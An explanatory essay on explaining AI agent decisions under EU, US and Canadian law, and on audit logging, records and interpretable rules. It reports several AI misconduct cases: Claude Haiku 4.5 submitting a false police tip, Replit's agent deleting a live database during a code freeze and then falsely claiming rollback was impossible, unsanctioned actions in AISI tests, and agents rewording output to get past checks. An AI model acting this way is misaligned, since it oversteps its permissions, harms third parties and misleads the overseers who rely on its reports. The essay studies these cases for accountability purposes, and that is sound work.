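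| 86, explanation | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect |

For high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety laws, such as those in medical devices, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

The amended rules leave doubt about when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The new timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not exempt Article 86 from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

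The transitional rules also exempt companies that build or use a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless they significantly change its design after that date. Every lending system in use in December 2026 is already on the market, so on a literal reading, no private lender owes anyone an Article 86 explanation yet. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. A person who is refused a loan in 2026 has a stronger case under the GDPR.

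### A bank's agent declines a loan

In an invented example, a bank's language model agent reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements. It records a monthly income of €2,100 and debts of €4,000, and sends both figures to a scoring tool. The tool uses a simple formula, in which $I$ is monthly income and $D$ is debt, both in euros:

$$\text{score} = 300 + 0.1\,I - 0.01\,D$$

The result is 300 + 210 − 40 = 470. The bank's minimum is 500, so the agent declines the loan. The bank could use four kinds of evidence to meet its duties, and each kind would help with different duties.

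The log of tool calls records which figures the agent sent, what score came back and what the agent did next. It would meet much of the logging duty in Article 12, and Article 26 would require the bank to keep it. It could also reveal a mistake. If the agent overlooked a second payslip and the applicant really earns €2,500, the correct score is 510 and she should have passed. But the log does not show why the agent missed the payslip, and a list of tool calls is unlikely to give her an intelligible explanation.

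An attribution score, such as one from SHAP, shows how much each figure moved the result. If the average applicant earns €2,700 and owes €2,000, the average score is 550. This applicant scored 80 points lower, 60 because of her income and 20 because of her debts. Put into plain words, these attributions could help the bank tell her the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires, and show which data counted, as the GDPR requires. They could also help a loan officer interpret the score. They do not show what would have got her the loan, and they describe the scoring tool rather than the agent that read her documents.

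The agent's reasoning text might contain the line "Score 470, minimum 500, decline." This text is most useful for oversight under Article 14, because a loan officer can compare it with the documents before the bank sends a refusal. It can also form part of the log if the system records it automatically. Sending it to the applicant as the explanation is risky, because models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them. This agent might have reacted to gambling payments in her bank statement without mentioning them, and the bank would then be describing to her a procedure it had not applied.

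The counterfactual comes closest to what the CJEU suggested. The bank could write to the applicant, "We recorded your income as €2,100. With an income of €2,400, you would have been accepted." She can then contest the decision by replying that she earns €2,500 and sending the missing payslip, without needing to know how a language model works.

She would also have scored exactly 500 if her debts had been €1,000 instead of €4,000. If there were no second payslip, paying off €3,000 might be easier for her than finding a better-paid job, so it matters which of the two counterfactuals the bank tells her, and it would be fairer to give both.

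The bank also has to check that its counterfactual holds for the whole system. Under the formula, an income of €2,400 would have produced a score of 500, but the agent might still have declined the loan because of something else in the documents. To find out, the bank would have to change the income in the documents and rerun the agent many times. If the agent approved the loan in only 70 of 100 reruns, "you would have been accepted" would be too strong. The bank could avoid much of this problem by letting the agent extract the figures and leaving the final decision to a fixed rule.

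None of the four would satisfy every duty. The bank would also need a loan officer with real authority to overrule the agent and, if it bought the system, the provider's instructions under Article 13.

### The United States and Canada

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so it avoids the GDPR's difficulty over what counts as solely automated.

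Regulation B requires less detail, though. Its official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. In the bank example, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" could be a lawful reason, but the applicant would not learn from it that the agent had recorded the wrong income.

Canada's federal banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models as well as conventional ones. The regulator expects banks to keep track of their models, assess the risks, and test and monitor them. The guideline makes banks answerable to the regulator but gives a refused customer no right to an explanation. A proposed Canadian law, Bill C-27, would have given people an explanation that included the "principal factors"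 behind a significant automated prediction, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

### Whether the explanations inform anyone

A company could comply with many of these rules by attaching an explanation tool to a model that nobody understands. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that this may be worse than giving no explanation. They mainly criticise two such tools, LIME and SHAP, whose explanations they call rationalisations.

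Their example is an imaginary law school that selects students by test score and college grades. A small neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants, and a simple linear rule makes 9. The school uses the network but explains its decisions with a straight line that roughly matches the network. A student with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4, so she could reach 3.0 and be rejected again.

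Babic and Cohen also imagine a prisoner who asks why a judge refused him parole. The judge's clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. The pattern may be a coincidence. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation "a kind of moral sedative" because it calms the person without telling him why he was refused. It could also mislead a campaign group into fighting a rule the judge never used.

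The law-school example is weaker than it first appears, because the line misleads the student only when the school uses it far from where it matches the network. LIME would fit a new line near her own scores. Babic and Cohen accept this, but they take giving different students different explanations as a sign of insincerity. However, if the network's boundary is curved, a small rise in test score can help one student more than another, so their explanations can differ and both be accurate.

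The school can avoid the problem by running the network itself to find the counterfactual. This would have given the student the right target of 3.4, at least until the school updated the network. Babic and Cohen say they do not object in principle to letting people try different inputs, though they expect limited benefits. Most of their criticism therefore does not apply to the CJEU's suggestion, provided the company tests the system that made the decision and not an approximation of it.

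They themselves prefer models simple enough to understand directly, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. In the law-school example, the simple model makes three more mistakes in 150. The bank's scoring formula is already simple enough, but a language model that reads payslips is not, and a bank might have no simple model that could read them.

People often defend explanation rules by saying that the law has never required a description of mechanisms. Nobody expects a loan officer to describe her brain activity; applicants need reasons they can challenge. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes this view of Article 86, saying that explanations under it must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU also held that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to let people express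 their point of view and contest the decision.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose argument Babic and Cohen discuss, thinks a bank whose model rejects an applicant can justify the decision with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income or a short work history. That reason doesn't have to be the one that led the model to reject the applicant. Babic and Cohen reply that someone who asks for a reason wants the real one. They compare the bank to a person who turns down a date by claiming never to date anyone under six feet tall, but soon starts dating someone who is five foot eight.

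The better version of the defence is that an explanation can leave out the mechanism but must still be true. If any acceptable reason would do, a bank whose model had rejected an applicant because of her race could tell her that her income was too low. If she proved that her income was sufficient, the bank could then point to her work history, and she would never get to contest the real reason. The CJEU rules this out for decisions under the GDPR by requiring the company to explain what it "actually applied", and Regulation B has a similar requirement in the United States. Under both, the applicant still relies on the bank to find out what its agent did.

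## The records a deployed agent would need to keep

A bank can find out what its agent did only if the evidence still exists when a customer complains. In two recent failures, the people affected had very little evidence.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filed a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. The model used the site's form to say it might have information about a case listed there. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached the police. They did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was filed. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received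 "false homicide tip"* gives the date of that notification.

A year earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which should have stopped all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. It then told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

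Lemkin also asked the agent why it had acted as it did, and in one reply it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. The language model probably wrote this because it is a plausible thing for a person to say after deleting a database, and it is not evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to establish "exactly what happened", NDTV reports. Replit would need records of the commands, permissions and backups to do that, because the agent had already been wrong about the backups.

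### A verdict in five parts

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, try to work out what such records must contain. They start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach, which has five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit and $c$ is the context in which it occurred. The verdict $\nu$ records whether the action complied with a stated policy, meaning a written rule rather than an agent's learned behaviour. The component or chain of components responsible for the action is $r$, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. In the kettle example, $s$ is the email refusing the refund, and $c$ includes the database query before it. The verdict $\nu$ is "violate" because the shop's refund window starts at delivery. The chain $r$ runs from the agent to whoever let it refuse claims without review.

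Each part of the verdict depends on one condition. The first condition is action recoverability: an auditor can reconstruct each important action from the record. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity separately. If the refund agent took ten relevant actions and the log lists all ten, coverage is 100%. If an auditor needs five facts about each action (the tool, the request, the result, the time and the caller) and the log records only the tool and the time, fidelity is 40%. From that log, the shop's manager could see that the agent queried the order database, but not whether the reply contained the delivery date.

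Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, approvals, blocked attempts and handoffs. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one reworded to get past the check. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

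Policy checkability means that a program can check from the record whether the agent followed a given rule. Responsibility attribution means that the record lets a reader trace an action back through every agent, tool and person involved, not just to the component that carried it out.

The last condition, evidence integrity, comes in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the next, entries cannot be deleted or reordered. The third level links each entry to the one before it with a fingerprint, a short number computed from the entry's contents:

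$$h_j = H(r_j,\, h_{j-1})$$

where $r_j$ is entry $j$, $h_j$ is its fingerprint and $H$ is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who changes an early entry changes its fingerprint and therefore every later one. The top level adds digital signatures, so that an outsider can check the record without relying on the system that wrote it.

Even at the top level, a company that holds its own signing key could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, unless somebody outside the company had already received some of the fingerprints. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a record later does not show what happened to it before it was signed.

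### One missing field

The best-known kind of bad log has too few entries. Nian and colleagues prove that a log can be useless for a given rule however many entries it has. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check rule $\pi$ against the record $\mathcal{L}$. If even one field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, then

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means that the record cannot settle whether the agent complied.

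Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve every refusal. Its log contains a million refusals, each with the time, the customer, the amount and the agent's stated reason, but it has no field for approval, so nobody can use it to establish that any refusal complied. A log of a thousand refusals that included this field would be far more useful.

Nian and colleagues say this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from calling the field necessary. Real rules may need the field only in some cases. If only refusals above €100 need approval, a €40 refusal complies whether or not the log has an approval field. Even so, the shop has to decide which rules it will want to check before it designs the log, since it can't add a missing field to last year's entries.

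The framework covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "No refusal without approval." Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule it can't handle. Many of the rules people care about most are of this kind.

### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of measurements. They scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with a program that looks for insecure code. It produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it. They argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce records an auditor can trust.

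That is reasonable but indirect, because the scan didn't measure logging, and a tool's security doesn't determine whether the project keeps a complete log. The raw count may also overstate the problem. Nian and colleagues used a later version of the program to scan another system, the AI assistant OpenClaw. The program reported 680 findings, and automated triage dismissed 615 as likely false positives. Most of the dismissed findings reflected permissions that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose.

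The second set of measurements concerns how much keeping good records would slow agents down. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person, and signs a record of the call and the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

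Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls were independent. Keeping the record adds very little overhead, but using the same program to stop bad actions would take some staff time to handle false alarms.

The third set concerns lost logs. The researchers slightly altered the probabilities with which several agents chose their words, to give each agent's text a hidden statistical signature. An auditor with the key could work out which agent wrote each part of a combined document. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 21 to 25% in a harsher test that removed every agent identifier. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to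 25% of the time, but competing methods scored at most about 4%, which suggests that the test was stricter than simply picking one agent from the group. The method works only if somebody plants the signature before the agents write anything, and it cannot recover what a tool returned or whether anyone approved an action.

All three programs come from the same group of researchers, as they acknowledge, and nobody has yet used them together to audit one real system from start to finish. The researchers studied only open-source projects and give no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough. The 8.3-millisecond figure is the most useful of these results because it removes the easiest excuse for not keeping records.

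### The police tip against the five conditions

Philadelphia's police have a good reason to want all five parts of the verdict. Fortune's account supplies some of them.

| Condition | What Fortune reports | What its account leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The model submitted a form on 18 July about a listed murder | The text of the tip and the model's earlier steps on the site |
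| Lifecycle coverage | The model was making up and performing tasks on random pages | Whether any check warned or stopped it, and when Anthropic first noticed |
| Policy checkability | Police say companies must prevent false submissions | Whether the model's instructions forbade submitting forms |
| Responsibility attribution | The model and the task were Anthropic's | Who chose live websites, and who was supposed to review the results |
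| Evidence integrity | Police found the tip in their own records | How Anthropic protects its transcripts from alteration |

Much of the right-hand column may not be public anywhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four categories. One covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", which seems to fit the tip. But Anthropic gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would, partly because the organisations involved asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The second reason applies more clearly to a case in which Claude exploited a software flaw than to a public tip form.

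The instructions, which outsiders haven't seen, matter most because the verdict on responsibility depends on them. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, but Fortune describes no obstacle in the Philadelphia case. A model that has to invent a task for a tip page and then perform it may simply have done what it was told, in which case the main fault lay with whoever directed it to live websites. If the instructions told it to stop before submitting anything, the model bears more of the blame.

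The 81-day delay also shows that somebody has to read the records, or at least search them, which the five conditions leave out. Nian and colleagues measure delay from the violation to the earliest moment when someone could determine it from the record. Anthropic's transcript may have contained everything necessary within seconds of the submission, in which case the delay by this measure would be close to zero, although nobody told the police until October.

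Such a search can come months after the event. Anthropic found the January 2026 attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act, would no longer have had a record of the attack.

### What an inquiry into "why" would add

Records that met all five conditions would establish what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who is answerable, but not why the model chose the action. Nian and colleagues say the records should cover the actions that matter for policy, "not every latent model state". This limit is sensible for assigning responsibility, because a court can hold the shop liable for a wrongful refusal without knowing which of the model's features were active.

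Someone who wants to know why, whether to repair the agent or to judge how likely it is to do the same thing again, would need several more things:

- **The exact model version**, along with its sampling settings and the version of the harness. Two models sold under one name can behave differently.
- **The complete reasoning text**, and the exact input at every step. If the software replaced part of the transcript with a summary, the investigator needs both the summary and what it replaced.
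- **Reproducible runs**, so that she can recompute what happened and compare it with what happens when she changes something.
- **A way to restart from any step**, which requires saved copies of the files, databases and websites the agent was using.
- **Access to the weights for outsiders**, or a developer willing to run experiments for them.

The inquiries into Claude Mythos 5 relied on nearly all of these, especially the saved transcripts and a model that researchers could still run.

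### Saving activations or recomputing them

It might seem that a company should also save the activations, since they are the closest thing to a record of the decision itself. Take an invented model with 80 layers, in which each token has a list of 8,192 numbers at every layer, and each number takes up two bytes. For a run of 100,000 tokens, saving one list per layer and token would take

$$8{,}192 \times 2 \times 80 \times 100{,}000 \approx 1.31 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bytes}$$

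or about 131 gigabytes. A shop whose agent did a thousand such runs a day would fill 131 terabytes daily. This would still leave out the attention patterns. If every layer had 64 sets of them, they would add about 51 terabytes for a single run.

At four bytes per token, the text of the run takes up 400 kilobytes, roughly 330,000 times less than the activations. With the text and the model's weights, an investigator can recompute the activations by feeding the saved tokens back through the model, which processes them without choosing any new ones. A transformer of this shape has about 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes, about as much as the activations from one long run. One saved copy of the weights can be used to recompute the activations of every run.

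Recomputing the activations is also quick. Processing the 100,000 tokens would take around 26 quadrillion arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for a high-end AI chip, that would take about a minute, although the weights would have to be spread over more than one chip. For almost any company, saving the text and the weights is much better than saving activations.

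The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of customers at once, can add numbers in a different order. The differences usually stay small as long as the investigator feeds in the saved tokens.

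### When the rerun goes differently

The errors matter more when the model has to generate the text again. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may change too. Saving the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, therefore doesn't guarantee an identical run. An investigator can recover what the network computed on the day by feeding in the saved text, but finding out what the agent tends to do in that situation requires generating new text over many runs.

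Reproducing an agent's bad behavior may take more runs than an investigator expects. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. If every new run had the same nine-in-43 chance, an investigator who tried five would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would take 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. So if a company reruns a customer's case a few times and can't reproduce the issue, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

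Restarting from a particular step is harder still, because the investigator also has to recreate the agent's surroundings. To rerun Lemkin's case, she would need his database as it was before the deletion, with the same permissions and the same notice of a code freeze. In the Philadelphia case, she would need a copy of the site from that day, because a successful rerun on the real site would send the police another false tip. Saving only the pages the agent visited would not be enough, since it might visit others in the rerun.

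### Retired models, hidden reasoning and private data

A legal dispute as long as CK's can outlast the model involved. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. If a shop rents its model from a developer, the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court. The shop's saved transcripts would still show what the agent did, but the shop could no longer rerun them on that version.

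Developers can prevent this cheaply, since one set of weights takes modest storage. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps a later inquiry possible, but it doesn't give the shop or the customer any right to have the old model run. The developer would also have to keep the software that turns text into tokens and runs the model, or be able to rebuild it.

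The shop may also never have had the complete reasoning text. Some developers show customers only a summary of it, partly to stop competitors from training on the original. Another model writes the summary, so the investigator is one step further from the decision. A shop is unlikely to get the access that the UK institute had.

As a compromise, the developer could keep the full text and give the shop a fingerprint of it on the day. If a court later ordered the developer to show the text to an expert, the expert could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the text. Nian and colleagues mention such cryptographic commitments as a plausible direction, but they haven't tested any.

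They also don't resolve the conflict between keeping complete records and protecting privacy. The refund agent's transcript contains a customer's email, her address and her purchases. Under European privacy law, companies should collect and keep no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with a rule to save everything in case somebody asks for an explanation. Saving activations instead of the text wouldn't protect her, because activations usually contain enough information to identify the input.

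Removing her entry later to delete her data would break the chain of fingerprints. The shop can avoid this by putting only a fingerprint of her data in the chain and storing the data elsewhere. It has to mix a random number into each fingerprint, however, or anyone could compute the fingerprints for "one earlier refund", "two earlier refunds" and so on, and see which one matched. Once the data are deleted, nobody can rerun the decision. The shop can keep full transcripts for a limited time and restrict who may read them, but it can't both delete the customer's data and preserve her chance of finding out why it turned her down.

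### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Most people who ask about a decision won't want the whole transcript. A group centred on Canada's Vector Institute has proposed giving them a Minimal Explanation Packet instead. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a version with three parts: the explanation, the evidence it rests on, and some sign of how reliable it is. For an airline agent, the explanation would link each piece of reasoning to an action. The evidence would include the customer's request, what the agent sent to each tool and what each tool returned. The reliability signals could be flags for faults such as inconsistent record-keeping, along with the results of replays.

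The third part is the most valuable because without it the packet is only a well-documented claim. But its value depends on which replays it includes. If the refund agent refuses in all 100 replays of the kettle case, the packet could accurately list perfect consistency. That would show that the refusal was not a fluke, but it would test the explanation only if some of the replays used an edited record.

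Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, give a longer version with six parts:

1. a summary of the agent's plan, including the options it rejected;
2. references to the evidence, with fingerprints;
3. the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool;
4. any safety rules that were triggered and any disparities between groups;
5. signatures and times;
6. an estimate of the energy and computation the run used.

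One proposal includes a gate that every decision must pass before the system releases it. The gate checks the signatures and fingerprints, then checks that the agent's actions agree with its plan to at least a threshold $\tau$ and that a measured gap between groups of people is at most $\epsilon$. If any check fails, the system flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls the decision back.

The gate would have let the kettle refusal through. The agent planned to check the order's age and refuse if the order was more than 30 days old, and it did exactly that. The gate checks whether the action matches the plan, so a mistaken plan can still pass. The fairness check measures a gap between groups, which a program can't calculate from one customer's transcript because it depends on many decisions.

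The gate may also act too late, because it assembles its packet from the tool calls in a run, and a tool call may itself be the harmful act. By the time the packet for the Philadelphia run was ready, the tip would have been in the police's records, and a rollback at Anthropic would not have removed it. Aegis checks each call before it happens, so it is better placed to stop such an act. The two could work together, with Aegis checking each call and supplying the signed entries that the gate builds its packet from.

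Raza and colleagues report no tests of the packet on a working system, and they leave $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ for others to set. So far the packet is mainly a useful checklist. It also has one practical advantage over a longer log, because a company can use the same record to give a customer a plain summary and an auditor signed evidence.

### Letting a simple rule decide

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing systems that people can't read, rather than trying to explain their decisions. She says people often wrongly assume that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data come as a table of meaningful facts, simple models frequently do about as well as opaque ones. Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few short rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were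 about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

Like the bank, the shop would still need a language model to read what customers send. But it could limit the model to filling in a form with the delivery date and the date of the request, and let a line of ordinary code decide:

$$\text{refund if}\quad \text{request date} - \text{delivery date} \le 30\ \text{days}$$

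The customer wrote 27 days after delivery, so she gets a refund. If she had been refused, the shop could give her the exact reason, and she could check it with a calendar. The four earlier refunds can't affect the decision, because the rule doesn't include them.

A model that had learned to distrust frequent claimants might still affect the outcome indirectly, by being slightly more likely to enter the order date where the delivery date should go. But a wrong date is much easier to catch than a hidden motive, because the manager only has to compare the form with the order record. She doesn't need the weights, the activations or a hundred reruns.

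The design has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the rule and decide what goes on the form, and Rudin accepts that building a good interpretable model can take more expertise and computing than training an opaque one. The rule also can't account for anything the form leaves out. If the customer wrote that she had been in hospital when the window closed, a person or a language model might make an exception, but the code would refuse her. The shop could send unusual cases to its staff, but it would then be paying people for work it bought the agent to avoid. A published rule is also easier to exploit, since a customer who knows about the 30-day limit can use a kettle for 29 days and then complain.

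The biggest limit is that many agents don't make one consequential decision that a company can settle with a rule. A coding agent chooses thousands of small steps, and nobody could write a formula for the next line of a program. But a company can restrict the dangerous steps with simple rules. Masad's first remedy at Replit automatically separated the database an agent works on from the one customers use. A similar rule might have let Claude Haiku 4.5 fill in forms on live websites but never submit them. These rules make it easy to explain why an action was possible or why the system blocked it, but not why the agent attempted it. They also block some useful work, since an agent that can never submit a form can't book a flight.
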